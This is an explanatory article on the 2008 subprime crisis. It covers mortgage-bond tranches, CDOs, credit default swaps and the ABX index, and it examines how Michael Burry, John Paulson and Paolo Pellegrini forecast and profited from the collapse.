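# Practitioners and theorists in forecasting financial crises: the investors who shorted the 2008 crash

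## Mortgage bonds, credit default swaps and the two kinds of forecaster

The subprime mortgage crisis was a collapse in the value of American home loans to people with poor credit histories and of the bonds that banks had built from those loans. It began in 2006 and 2007, and by September 2008 it had become the largest financial crisis in decades. According to *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008), lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans in 2001 and $625 billion in 2005, by which time banks were turning about three quarters of the new loans into bonds.

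Most economists, central bankers and mortgage professionals did not expect a disaster. A small number of investors bet that mortgage bonds would fail, and some of them made fortunes. People often describe this as a victory for those who had studied how the mortgage market worked over those who trusted theory. Judging that claim requires knowing what the investors bet against, how the bets paid, and what they had to forecast correctly.

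### From a home loan to a bond

Lenders rarely kept the subprime loans they made. They sold them to banks, which put them in pools of thousands. A trust that owned the pool issued bonds and paid the bondholders out of the borrowers' monthly payments. These bonds are called mortgage-backed securities (MBS). Ashcraft and Schuermann examined one pool in detail. It came from New Century Financial, a large subprime lender, in the spring of 2006, and held a little under 4,000 loans averaging $223,221, for a total of $881.5 million. Nearly half were on homes in California or Florida.

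The trust sold claims on this pool in tranches, slices ranked by the order in which they take losses. The lowest tranche takes every loss until it is wiped out, then the next one up starts to lose, and so on. Rating agencies, which grade bonds for safety, rated the top tranches AAA, the ones below AA, A and BBB, and those near the bottom BB. Investors wanted more interest for holding lower tranches. The weakest BBB tranche of the New Century deal paid 2.05 percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark for what banks charged one another for loans, while one of the AAA tranches paid 0.07 points above it.

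Scaled down to a pool of $100 million, with tranches of the same letter added together, the proportions of the deal give these losses:

| Tranche | Size | Pool loses 5% | Pool loses 10% | Pool loses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $79.35m | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| AA | $9.20m | nothing | nothing | $8.55m (93%) |
| A | $4.90m | nothing | $3.45m (70%) | everything |
| BBB | $3.45m | $1.90m (55%) | everything | everything |
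| BB | $1.70m | everything | everything | everything |
| Unrated | $1.40m | everything | everything | everything |

The BBB slice is very thin. It is still intact when the pool has lost 3.1 percent, but is wiped out by the time losses reach 6.55 percent. If selling a foreclosed house recovers half the loan, foreclosures on about 13 percent of the loans would wipe out the BBB slice, while more than 41 percent would have to go into foreclosure before the AAA holders lost any money.

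The table somewhat understates the protection of the lower tranches because it leaves out surplus interest. The New Century borrowers paid 8.30 percent on average, which left the trust 2.11 percent a year to cover losses after it had paid its costs and its bondholders. Bond dealers estimated that, with this surplus, a typical pool had to lose 9 percent before the weakest BBB tranche lost anything, about twice the cushion beneath it. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, counted only the cushion and put the pool loss that would wipe out an average BBB tranche at 8 percent. Neither figure is exact, because the value of the surplus depends on when the losses arrive. On either figure, the outcome for a BBB bond depended on whether its pool lost somewhat less or somewhat more than a tenth of its principal.

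### The 2/28 loan

The design of the loans largely determined the size of the loss. About 69 percent of the subprime loans that went into bonds in 2006 were 2/28s, thirty-year loans with a fixed interest rate for two years and an adjustable rate for the remaining twenty-eight. The average plain 2/28 in the New Century pool charged 8.64 percent at first and then LIBOR plus 6.22 points. If LIBOR stayed at its initial 5.31 percent, the rate would rise to 11.53 percent in two steps, increasing the monthly payment by 26 percent. A household that had spent 40 percent of its income on the loan would then spend about 50 percent.

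Few people expected borrowers to pay that. In *The Panic of 2007* (2008), the finance professor Gary Gorton argues that the contract all but forced the borrower to refinance, meaning to replace the loan with a new one before the higher rate took effect. If the house had gained value, the borrower owned a larger share of it and was a safer customer, so the lender could offer a new loan. If it had not, the lender could refuse. In his account, subprime lenders were betting on house prices every two or three years and were safe only while prices rose.

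The rate increases on 2/28 loans did much less harm than the popular story of "exploding" loans suggests. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, followed 2/28 loans from three different months. The rate on loans from January 2005 jumped from 7.5 to 11.4 percent after two years, but missed payments did not rise when it did. Market rates had fallen by the time the loans from January 2007 adjusted, so those loans never got more expensive, yet they performed worst of the three. These results fit rather well with Gorton's view that the weak point of a 2/28 was its dependence on house prices.

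### Bonds made of BBB bonds

BBB tranches were hard to sell, unlike AAA tranches. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, quotes a Credit Suisse banker on the industry's response: "So we created the investor." That investor was the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a second bond that bought the lower-rated tranches of many mortgage-backed securities and issued tranches of its own. Foote and colleagues describe a typical CDO as a collection of 90 to 100 such tranches, most of them rated BBB.

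Most of the new tranches were rated AAA. In an example from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Glossary of Financial Terms* (2010), $750 million of subprime loans yields $600 million of AAA bonds. Repackaging the BBB and lower tranches in a CDO raises the AAA total to nearly $630 million without changing any of the loans.

The justification was diversification. The rating agencies assumed a low default correlation, meaning that one BBB tranche could fail without many others failing at the same time. The AAA tranches' safety depended on this assumption, as the pool in the table shows. Suppose a CDO holds a hundred such BBB slices and has a cushion of 25 percent beneath its AAA tranches, the average Cordell and colleagues report for CDOs of this kind. If ten slices are wiped out and the others are unharmed, the CDO loses 10 percent and its AAA holders lose nothing. If instead every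 pool in the country loses 5 percent, each slice loses 55 percent and the CDO's AAA holders lose about 40 percent. If every pool loses 10 percent, the CDO is worthless, while the AAA holders of the original mortgage bonds still lose nothing. Cordell and colleagues count $641 billion of these CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007 and estimate the eventual write-downs at $420 billion.

### How to bet against a bond

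Until the mid-2000s, an investor who thought a mortgage bond would fail could do little except not buy it. The credit default swap (CDS) let investors bet against the bond. The buyer of a swap pays the seller a yearly premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named bond loses principal. The buyer need not own the bond. Swaps on companies' debts had existed since 1994, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010) dates the standard contract for mortgage bonds to June 2005 (Cordell and colleagues say July). Under this contract, the seller pays as losses occur, covers missed interest, and gets money back if the bond later recovers.

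An investor who buys protection on $10 million of a BBB bond at 2.67 percent a year pays $267,000 annually. The seller owes the investor $5.5 million if the bond loses 55 percent of its principal, and $10 million if it loses all of it. The premium therefore determines the break-even probability, the chance of failure above which the purchase makes money on average. The buyer can lose the premiums, which add up if the bond takes a long time to fail, and the seller may be unable to pay.

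The sellers of these swaps were largely "synthetic" CDOs, which collected swap premiums instead of buying bonds. The people who bet against subprime therefore supplied the swaps needed to create more CDOs. The commission's staff put the issuance of CDOs with a substantial synthetic part at $10 billion in 2004 and $117 billion in 2006. Because any number of swaps can refer to the same bond, $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets, according to Cordell and colleagues.

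In January 2006 dealers launched the ABX, an index of swaps on subprime bonds. Each series covered twenty recent deals and had five sub-indices by rating, from AAA down to BBB-minus. The yearly premium was fixed at launch (2.67 percent for the weakest sub-index of the first series), and after that only the price moved. A new buyer of protection paid 5 percent of the insured amount up front when the price was 95, and 25 percent when it was 75. *The Madness*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, calls the index a barometer of confidence.

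Because the index had a daily price, a bet against it could also make money before any bond had failed. The BBB sub-index for loans from early 2006 fell from 95 to below 75 in the first two months of 2007, earning about $2 million for an investor with $10 million of protection. At that point, the New Century pool from the same period had recorded almost no losses, though 6 percent of its loans were in foreclosure.

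### From boom to panic, 2003 to 2008

The main events run as follows. The yearly CDO totals are the commission's estimates.

- 2003 to 2005: CDO issuance rises from $22 billion to $106 billion a year. New subprime lending reaches its peak in 2005.
- June 2005: Dealers adopt the standard swap contract for mortgage bonds.
- January 2006: Trading in the ABX begins.
- Spring 2006: House prices peak, and a nationwide fall begins later in the year. CDO issuance doubles all the same, to $217 billion for 2006.
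- December 2006 to April 2007: The first subprime lenders fail. Ownit Mortgage Solutions files for bankruptcy at the end of December and New Century on 2 April. In between, the ABX drops sharply, lenders have to buy back loans that went bad within months, and the banks that finance them ask for more collateral.
- June 2007: Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns report enormous losses on subprime securities.
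- August 2007: Panic breaks out in the markets where banks borrow for short periods.
- March 2008: JPMorgan buys Bear Stearns in a government-assisted sale that saves it from bankruptcy.
- September 2008: The government takes over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman Brothers goes bankrupt, and the government bails out the insurer AIG, which had sold swaps on CDOs.

House prices peaked more than two years before Lehman went bankrupt. An investor could be right about the peak without having any view about the bankruptcy.

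### Three things that "predicting the crisis" can mean

A person credited with predicting the crisis may have predicted that house prices would fall, that subprime bonds would fail once they did, or that the banking system would seize up as a result. Each of these forecasts requires different knowledge.

A price forecast predicts the path of house prices, while a conditional forecast predicts mortgage losses for an assumed path. A forecaster can be good at one and bad at the other, and the clearest example comes from Lehman Brothers. In August 2005 two of its analysts published expected losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios, which Foote and colleagues reproduce. If house prices fell by 5 percent a year, the analysts wrote, the pool would lose 17.1 percent, enough to do massive damage to all but the highest-rated tranches. That was a good conditional forecast, since prices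 fell further than this and a later estimate put the losses on comparable loans at about 22 percent. But their price forecast was bad. They called this scenario "meltdown" and gave it a probability of 5 percent, compared with 30 percent for scenarios in which prices rose by at least 8 percent a year.

The expected loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times its loss. The meltdown scenario adds about 0.9 percentage points to the expected loss if its probability is 5 percent, and about 8.6 if its probability is 50 percent. The same conditional losses can therefore support buying BBB bonds or betting against them, depending on the house-price forecast.

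However, short-sellers of the lowest-rated tranches needed to predict only that house prices would stop rising, not that they would crash. Lehman's analysts expected a loss of 11.1 percent if prices stayed flat, and thought this would wipe out those tranches.

Predicting the seizure of the banking system also required knowing who held the bonds and how they had financed them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the housing collapse set off the crisis, which became full-blown because risky mortgages had become embedded throughout the financial system. Much of the damage spread through repo, short-term borrowing in which a bank puts up bonds as security. According to Gorton (2009), in *Information, Liquidity, and the (Ongoing) Panic of 2007*, when the ABX plunged, repo lending dried up and the prices of the swaps diverged from the prices of the bonds they referred to. None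 of this appears in a mortgage prospectus. Buyers of swaps could profit without a general banking failure, which threatened them because the sellers who owed them money were themselves financial firms.

### Practitioners, theorists and mortgage insiders

Here, a practitioner is someone who makes forecasts by inspecting or working with the securities, firms and contracts concerned. A theorist makes forecasts from economic theory or from a model built on it. The difference is in how they arrive at the forecast, and job titles are a poor guide to it. Practitioners also use formal models, which are explicit rules or sets of equations that turn data into forecasts.

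A mortgage insider is someone who worked in making, packaging, rating or trading mortgages before 2005. A practitioner need not be an insider. Michael Burry, who ran the hedge fund Scion Capital, had trained as a doctor and had never worked in mortgages, but he read the prospectuses of the bonds he bet against. Insiders could also forecast with formal models, as the Lehman analysts did.

People commonly see the 2008 crash as a case where practice beat theory. In this account, the winning investors looked at the actual loans, saw that the borrowers could not repay, and acted, while economists and rating agencies relied on models that had never been tested against a national fall in house prices. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010) is the best-known source of this view. It presents Burry as probably the only investor who read the loan documents the way an old-fashioned bank would have before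 lending.

Foote and colleagues dispute most of this. The biggest winner, John Paulson, had specialized in company mergers and had never traded a mortgage. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini credited their success to a bet on house prices, based on a chart of how far prices had risen above their long-run trend, rather than to any insight into how lenders made loans. The people who knew the loans best did badly. Bear Stearns executives, for example, had put their own money into the two funds that collapsed in 2007. Foote and colleagues also cite *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2013), which found that managers in the securitization business were no less likely than other people to buy a house at the peak. On this view, the divide was between people who thought house prices would keep rising and people who were willing to bet that they would not.

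The first part of the challenge, that the winners were outsiders, counts against the idea that mortgage insiders knew best, but an outsider who studies the contracts is still a practitioner. The second part, that they won by being right about house prices, is more damaging, because a chart with a trend line is a formal model, if a very simple one. But someone with only a view on house prices would not know that BBB tranches are thin, that a swap on one costs a few percent a year, or that the tranches fail even if prices only stop rising. Somebody had to work that out from the securities. One of the people who did so at Paulson's firm was Sihan Shu, who had come from Lehman Brothers, where he co-wrote the August 2005 forecast.

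## Michael Burry and the loan documents

Burry is the usual example of a practitioner who saw what the theorists missed. He had mainly picked stocks and had never taken an accounting course when he taught himself the mortgage market from the filings that bond issuers had to make public. According to Scion Capital's *2006 Third Quarter Letter* (2006), his first fund opened in November 2000 and gained 45 percent in 2001, when the S&P 500 lost 12 percent.

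Burry explained his reasoning most fully in 2010 and 2011, after the crash had proved him right and he had reason to remember himself as certain. Two documents he wrote for clients in the autumn of 2006, before the bet paid off, are a useful check on those accounts, as is Lewis's *Betting on the Blind Side* (2010), an extract from *The Big Short*. Burry did nearly everything by email, and Lewis told NPR, in *The Outsiders Who Foresaw The Subprime Crisis*, that the emails gave him a real-time record of events.

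### A house-price forecast made from loan terms

"What you want to watch are the lenders, not the borrowers," Burry told Lewis, because borrowers will always take a good deal. In a lecture at Vanderbilt University, *Missteps to Mayhem* (2011), he described how falling interest rates had let people pay more for houses from 2001 to 2003. By 2003 mortgage rates had stopped falling, so lenders that wanted to keep growing changed the terms of their loans to make expensive houses affordable. In his letters Burry called this "credit extension by instrument".

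The first instrument Burry noticed was the interest-only loan, on which the borrower repays no principal in the early years. Such loans can push up house prices because they let buyers borrow more. A household that can pay $1,200 a month can borrow about $200,000 on an ordinary thirty-year loan at 6 percent, or $240,000 if it pays only the interest. In the autumn of 2004, Burry pointed out to his clients that Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, had increased its subprime lending by 158 percent in a year while its total lending fell by 24 percent.

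Burry reasoned that if each further rise in house prices depended on looser loan terms, prices would peak when lenders could not loosen terms any more. The sign of that would be a loan that required almost no monthly payment from weak borrowers. In 2005 he found one in the pay-option adjustable-rate mortgage, which lets the borrower pay less than the interest due and adds the shortfall to the debt. He called this "peak credit". He expected prices to fall after the peak, because such loans made sense to lenders only while prices rose. Once prices stalled, lenders would withdraw the loans, and the buyers who depended on them would drop out of the market.

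Burry took his evidence from documents, but this argument is economic theory about what sets house prices and what must happen when credit reaches its limit. No prospectus contains it, and many people who knew the loans as well as he did did not believe it.

### What he read and which bonds he chose

A prospectus for a mortgage bond ran to about 130 pages, and a website sold access to every such prospectus for $100 a year. By Lewis's account, Burry scanned hundreds and read dozens in late 2004 and early 2005. According to Foote and colleagues, the issuer reported how the loans were distributed by credit score and by loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the price of the house. The issuer also reported how many borrowers had proved their income and assets. The code SIVA, for example, meant the borrower had only stated an income but the lender had verified the assets.

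By the summer of 2005, Burry said, interest-only loans often made up more than 40 percent of a subprime pool, up from 10 percent a year earlier. In some pools, 40 percent of the loans were for second or vacation homes. More buyers were also taking out a second mortgage together with the first, leaving them with little of their own money in the house. In the lecture as delivered, transcribed in *Michael Burry Speech at Vanderbilt* (2011), he added that not every document disclosed these second loans.

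Burry believed that only he and the lawyers who drafted the prospectuses read them. He may have been nearly right, but his advantage was smaller than that suggests. Foote and colleagues note that most investors used a commercial database of individual loans and a program called Intex, which contained the payment rules of every bond. These investors could see as clearly as he could which loans had undocumented incomes. Reading the prospectuses helped him more in deciding which bonds to bet against.

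In the October 2006 letter, Burry told clients that he had rejected most pools even between March and September 2005, when the industry was at its most complacent. Many of their managers had protected bondholders with tools such as mortgage insurance, interest-rate swaps and extra loans added to the pool. The vast majority of the mortgage bonds he bet against were 2005 tranches rated Baa2 or Baa3 by the rating agency Moody's, equivalent to BBB and BBB-minus. Protection on these bonds cost more, and by his own estimate they depended on about the worst 5 percent of the loans made that year.

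Burry explained the method to clients in a primer, which Market Folly's *Michael Burry & Scion Capital's Primer on Credit Default Swaps* (2010) dates to 7 November 2006. *Scion Capital's 2006 Letter to Shareholders* (Eustice, 2015) reprints much of it. His example was PPSI 2005-WLL1, a pool of about $845 million in loans that a subsidiary of the lender Ameriquest had turned into bonds in March 2005. AAA tranches made up 79 percent of the pool, and the BBB-minus tranche, worth $5.9 million, made up 0.7 percent. Leaving aside surplus interest, the BBB-minus tranche would start to lose money once losses passed 4.05 percent of the pool, and would be wiped out at 4.75 percent.

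The example also shows how a pool can look safer as it gets worse. When borrowers refinance, the trust uses the money to repay the AAA holders first. By November 2006 the pool's AAA tranches had shrunk from $668 million to $244 million. Assuming the trust had repaid none of the lower tranches and the pool had taken no losses, the BBB-minus cushion had grown from 4 percent of the loans to about 8 percent. But the borrowers who had left were those another lender would accept, and Burry wrote that "our focus is on those who cannot" refinance.

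Late in 2005, issuers began to add more protection to new mortgage pools, and Burry thought most of the later bonds were worse to bet against than those from the middle of the year.

### Why the second half of 2007

Burry used the loan contracts to estimate when his swaps would pay. About 80 percent of the mortgages in a typical subprime pool had adjustable rates, and their low initial rates ended on average 20 to 24 months after the pool was formed. Most of Burry's pools dated from spring to late summer 2005, so he expected the greatest stress in the second half of 2007. A lender usually treated a loan as delinquent for about 90 days before starting foreclosure, and then needed another 90 to 180 days to sell the house. The pool recorded a loss only after the sale. Burry therefore expected his swaps to pay two to two and a half years after the bonds were issued.

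Burry told his clients not to expect a payout in the first year, and probably not in the second. He therefore expected to pay premiums for a long time without a return.

### Getting banks to write the swaps

In 2004 Burry bought credit default swaps on companies that a housing slump would hurt, such as mortgage lenders and mortgage insurers. This was an indirect bet, because a slump might cost these companies money without bankrupting them. According to Lewis, Burry thought of a more direct bet, buying swaps on the mortgage bonds themselves, while reading a textbook on credit derivatives on 19 March 2005. He wanted to buy early because he thought nobody would sell these swaps once the danger was obvious.

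As far as he could tell, no such swap existed, so he called seven banks, including some he knew from trading the debt of troubled companies. Five did not know what he was talking about, but Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs were interested. He did not call Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers because he thought they were so exposed to mortgages that they might not be able to pay him.

Burry wanted a standard contract, so that he could buy a swap from one dealer and sell it to another, and he waited until the industry had nearly agreed on one. He also demanded daily collateral. If a swap gained value, the bank had to post cash to Scion's account the next day, which limited what Scion could lose if the bank failed. In *I Saw the Crisis Coming. Why Didn't the Fed?* (2010), a newspaper article he wrote after Alan Greenspan had attributed his success to luck, Burry said he knew that dealers did not demand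 daily collateral from the insurer AIG.

Burry and Deutsche Bank agreed on the first trades on 19 May 2005 and executed them in the first days of June. According to Shortform's summary of Lewis's book, the trades totaled $60 million, divided equally among six bonds.

Burry tried to raise a separate fund in the summer of 2005 to bet against tens of billions of dollars of mortgages, but his investors were sceptical and the fund never started. In the end he held swaps on about $1.8 billion of mortgage bonds and on a larger amount of corporate debt, about $6.6 billion, including that of AIG, Countrywide, Washington Mutual, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Burry also said he had written to his staff in April 2005 that a cut in AIG's credit rating could set off a run on the company through demands for collateral. If he did, he had forecast a fall in house prices, the failure of the bonds and at least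 part of the banking crisis.

### The cost of being early

Burry could have taken a quick profit. According to Shortform's *Michael Burry's "Big Short" of the Housing Market*, three banks offered to buy back his swaps at generous prices before the end of 2005. He kept them, and 2006 went badly for him.

At 2.67 percent a year, the ABX rate for BBB-minus tranches, premiums on $1.8 billion of protection would cost $48 million annually. The fall in the market premium was a larger problem. If a fund has agreed to pay 2.67 percent a year for protection on $10 million of bonds, and new buyers can get the same protection for 2 percent, the fund will overpay by about $270,000 over four years. It has to report that loss at once, even if the bonds are closer to failing than before.

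House prices were slipping by early 2006 and a record number of loans made the previous summer had gone bad early, yet protection got cheaper. Burry blamed synthetic CDOs and the ABX, which brought in sellers of protection who wanted the income and did little analysis. In the first nine months of 2006, the Scion Value Fund lost 17.4 percent while the S&P 500 gained 8.5 percent. The swaps accounted for nearly all of the loss, and the fund's stocks and bonds broke even.

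By then, the performance of the loans supported Burry's view. At the end of September 2006, loans that were at least 60 days late, in bankruptcy, in foreclosure or repossessed came to 1.47 times the cushion beneath his Baa3 tranches. The tranches could still survive, because a lender recovers part of a bad loan by selling the house. But Burry reported that losses on such sales had risen from 10–15 percent at the start of the year to 30–45 percent. At 45 percent, losses on the troubled loans would have used up about two thirds of the cushion.

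The banks that had sold Burry the swaps also decided what they were worth. He had agreed to this to reassure his investors, but by October 2006 he regretted it. He compared the arrangement to buying a stock from a short-seller who then sets its price. He argued with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley over valuations for months. Low valuations were dangerous because, according to LitCharts' *The Big Short*, a study guide to Lewis's book, the banks could cancel the trades if Scion's assets fell far enough, and some investors would soon be free to withdraw their money.

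Burry responded by moving the mortgage swaps into a side pocket, a part of a fund from which investors cannot withdraw until the manager sells the assets. His October letter listed three investments held this way but not the swaps, so he moved them later. Investors were furious, and some threatened to sue. Joel Greenblatt, one of his earliest backers, pressed him to give up the bet. Burry closed his Hong Kong office, cut salaries, laid off staff and considered liquidating the fund in December 2006. To raise cash, he sold billions of dollars of his corporate swaps, many for less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Scion finished the year down 18.4 percent, according to Shortform's *Side Pocketing in Hedge Funds*.

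The mortgage swaps began to pay in 2007. Burry believed Goldman Sachs had started making the same bet in December 2006 and wanted low prices while it was still buying. Premiums rose sharply from late June. He sold most of his swaps that year, still under pressure from investors, auctioned the rest in early 2008 and closed Scion later that year. Foote and colleagues put the profit at almost $1 billion. Over its life, the fund returned nearly 500 percent after fees, according to Law Street Media's *The Big Short Goes Long*, while the S&P 500 gained about 3 percent. The fund had been up 135 percent at the end of September 2006, so an investor who stayed from then until it closed ended with about two and a half times what their stake had been worth.

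### Limits to arbitrage

Economists often use "arbitrage" loosely to mean trading against a wrong price until it corrects. Textbook theory assumes that traders who spot a wrong price will have the money to trade against it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny questioned that assumption in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). The specialists who can recognize a wrong price mostly manage other people's money. Their investors cannot check the analysis, so they judge the manager by recent returns. If the price moves further from the correct one, the manager loses money, investors withdraw theirs, and the manager has to close the trade just when the potential profit is largest.

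Their model expresses this in one equation. If a fund starts with capital F and makes a trading loss L, it is left with F − aL, where a measures how strongly investors react to poor results. When a is 1, the fund's capital falls only by the trading loss. When a is greater than 1, investors also withdraw money. If a is 1, a $100 million fund that loses $18 million is left with $82 million. If a is 3, it is left with $46 million and must close much of its position, however good its forecast was.

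Scion's mortgage swaps and corporate swaps rested on the same forecast, and both were losing money in 2006. Burry blocked withdrawals from the mortgage swaps, kept as many of them as he could and made a fortune. He had to sell many of the corporate swaps to raise cash, at close to zero, less than two years before AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed rescuing. He estimated that these sales cost the fund billions of dollars in gains. That figure is hypothetical, since he closed his remaining positions well before the rescues, but the sales clearly reduced the fund's gains.

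It is hard to blame the investors entirely, because in December 2006 a manager who was early would have reported the same returns as one who was wrong. The delinquency figures in Burry's letter helped somewhat to distinguish the two, but to use them an investor had to understand tranches and trust his choice of bonds. The side pocket worked because it took the decision to withdraw away from investors, and it would have done the same for a manager with a bad forecast.

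### Did the end of the low rates cause the defaults?

Burry was right about when the loans would fail, but the evidence is against his reason, which was that borrowers' payments would rise. Foote and colleagues examined American foreclosures from 2007 to 2010 and compared the borrower's payment at the first default with the original payment. It was the same in 84 percent of cases and higher in only 12 percent. They treat 12 percent as an upper limit on the share of foreclosures that fixed-rate loans would have prevented, since many people with fixed-rate loans also lost their homes.

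These figures cover the whole mortgage market, and 59 percent of the foreclosures were on fixed-rate loans, so they are not a direct test of Burry's pools. The 2/28 loans from January 2005 are a much closer match, and on those, missed payments did not rise with the rate. Fixed rates did not protect subprime borrowers much either. Among subprime loans made from 2005 to 2007, 53 percent of those with adjustable rates fell at least 90 days behind at some point, compared with 48 percent of those with fixed rates. Foote and colleagues think even this gap mostly reflects weaker borrowers choosing adjustable loans.

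Burry's own records also suggest that the loans did not need a rate increase to fail. In his 2010 article he noted that subprime loans made in mid-2005 were already going bad by December of that year, although the borrowers were still paying the low initial rate. When he reported the troubled loans in his pools in October 2006, most of the rate increases were still six to twelve months away, which he took to mean that the worst was yet to come.

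Burry's date may have been right for another reason. House prices began to fall nationally in 2006, and by Burry's account six to nine months could pass between a borrower's first missed payments and a recorded loss. The fall in prices and this delay would be enough to produce heavy losses from 2007 on, whatever happened to the interest rates.

The best defence of his analysis is Gorton's point that subprime loans depended on refinancing, and therefore on rising house prices. Borrowers with poor credit often run into trouble, for example by losing a job. If they can neither refinance nor sell the house for enough to repay the loan, they default, most likely before their original payment has changed. The same is true of fixed-rate borrowers. This explains why most foreclosed borrowers still had their original payment, and why the 2/28 loans from January 2007 did worst, since those borrowers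 had bought near the top of the market and had no gains to draw on. Burry understood this. In the lecture he said that the risk was low while prices rose strongly, "thanks to refinancing options", and his primer concentrated on borrowers who could not refinance. But anyone who defends him this way concedes much of what Foote and colleagues argue, because on this view the loans failed when house prices stopped rising.

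Burry also treated declining loan quality as a sign that lenders were running out of ways to grow, an argument that does not depend on borrowers' payments rising. In many pools, the share of interest-only loans jumped from 10 to more than 40 percent within a year, and house prices peaked within about a year of that jump. However, Burry misjudged how new some of the loans were. In the lecture he described the pay-option mortgage as "never before seen in a widely standardized format". Foote and colleagues trace it to 1980 and report that it made up a third of new Californian mortgages in 1996, which was followed by a decade of rising prices. Banks kept almost all of these loans until 2004, so few of them appeared in earlier data on securitized loans, and someone who learned the market from bond filings could easily mistake an old product for a new one. The rapid spread of loose terms may still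 be a good warning sign, but one housing crash cannot establish that, and Burry had begun to worry in 2003, some three years before the peak.

Foote and colleagues also object that most of the risky loans succeeded. Only about 10 percent of the borrowers who took out loans with little or no documentation in 2005 were in serious trouble two years later. This is a fair reply to people who say the loans were designed to fail, but it is a weaker objection to Burry's argument. He had bet against tranches that a loss of 5 to 10 percent of the pool could wipe out, which could happen even if most borrowers kept paying.

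Burry's careful choice of bonds mattered less than he expected. In an October 2006 letter to clients, he mocked hedge funds that bought protection on every BBB tranche they could find, and said that bonds from 2005 were more likely to fail than those from 2006. The 2006 loans performed worse. Even the pools from late 2005 lost far more than a typical BBB tranche could survive, so an investor who bought protection on such tranches at random would also have done very well. But Burry could not count on losses that large, and he wrote in the letter that he was "not betting on housing Armageddon". If house prices had only levelled off, pool losses would have been close to the point where BBB tranches begin to fail, and his choice of pools could have decided whether he was paid.

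## John Paulson and Cornwall Capital, outsiders to the mortgage market

John Paulson's firm made about fifteen times as much as Burry from the collapse of subprime bonds. Paulson had been a mergers banker at Bear Stearns before he founded Paulson & Co. in 1994. A rival fund manager called him "not even a housing or mortgage guy", according to an extract from Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Greatest Trade Ever* (2009) posted on the blog Isegoria. The partners of Cornwall Capital, a much smaller firm, were also new to mortgages.

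Paulson was less of an outsider to bonds in general. Zuckerman (2008) notes in a newspaper profile, *Trader Made Billions on Subprime*, that Paulson had often bet against bonds in an earlier job and bought the debt of struggling companies after the 2001 slump. He knew how a bet on a default worked but lacked a view on housing.

### Pellegrini's trend line

In 2005 Paulson expected the American economy to weaken, so he bet against the bonds of companies such as auto suppliers. The bonds kept rising, even those of companies already in bankruptcy. He told his staff to find a bubble they could bet against, and they settled on housing.

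Paulson asked one of his analysts, Paolo Pellegrini, to find out whether houses were overpriced. Pellegrini collected national prices back to 1975 and found no link between them and interest rates, which gave Paulson reason to doubt the mortgage specialists who kept telling him that the Federal Reserve could save the market by cutting rates. Pellegrini then used a regression to draw a trend line through the prices. After inflation, prices had risen by 1.4 percent a year from 1975 to 2000 and by over 7 percent a year over the next five years. He concluded that they would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to the trend. He also noticed that prices had fallen below the trend line in every earlier decline.

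These growth rates do not imply a 40 percent fall. If prices were on the trend line in 2000, at a level of 100, five years of growth at 1.4 percent would take the trend to 107, and five years at 7 percent would take prices to 140. Prices would then be 31 percent above the trend and would have to fall 24 percent to return to it. The fall would be 40 percent only if real prices had risen by about 12 percent a year.

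The 7 percent figure itself looks sound. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Housing Prices* put the rise in house prices over the five years to early 2006 at 56.5 percent before inflation. That is 9.4 percent a year, or about 7 percent after inflation.

Pellegrini's figure of 1.4 percent is less certain. Case (2008) reports that the government's house-price index rose by 5.9 percent a year from 1975 to 2006, while consumer prices rose by 4.3 percent. Adjusted for consumer prices, house prices grew by only about 1.5 percent a year with the boom included, so growth before the boom must have been slower than 1.4 percent. This uncertainty matters little, because even with no trend growth the required fall would be only 29 percent.

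Prices may already have been above the line in 2000, since the Congressional Research Service dates the start of the rapid rise to the third quarter of 1997. But they would have had to be about 27 percent above it to account for the whole gap, which is a lot for less than three years. Someone may also have confused a rise with a fall, because five years of 7 percent growth add up to a 40 percent rise. That is a guess, and the published extracts from Zuckerman's book do not show which explanation is right.

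The choice of index matters more than any of this. BloodhoundRealty's *Another 25 ouch that's going to leave a mark*, a post on a property blog, extended the 1975–1999 trend to 2009. To reach the trend, prices had to fall 27 percent from their peak on the government index, and between 49 and 60 percent on the Case-Shiller index, a private index of repeat sales. Pellegrini's data probably came from the government index, because the national Case-Shiller series starts only in 1987. A slide in T2 Partners' *An Overview of the Housing/Credit Crisis And Why There Is More Pain* also suggests this, since it shows house prices far above a trend line and credits both the government index and a Paulson presentation.

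### How far prices fell

By the middle of 2009, house prices had fallen more than 30 percent from their 2006 peak, according to the extract in Greenbackd's *John Paulson and the greatest trade ever* (2009). Consumer prices rose by about 6 percent over those three years, so the fall was about 34 percent after inflation. That is closer to Pellegrini's 40 percent than to the 24 percent his growth rates imply.

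But this is roughly the fall in the Case-Shiller index. The government index was down only 6 percent when BloodhoundRealty made its calculation. That index is built largely from loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought or guaranteed, so it leaves out much of the subprime market. In *The Greatest Trade Ever*, an April 2010 review of the book, Greenspun (2010) judged that the 40 percent fall had not happened, using a chart on which prices were still about where they had been in 2005. Pellegrini's forecast therefore did well on the Case-Shiller index but badly, at least by then, on the government index, which is probably the one he used.

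His observation that prices always fell through the trend line is weaker than it sounds, because real national prices had fallen only twice since 1975, in the early 1980s and the early 1990s. The major busts Case lists were regional, in Texas, the Northeast and California. Prices are also bound to be below a regression line some of the time, because the line is fitted through the middle of the data.

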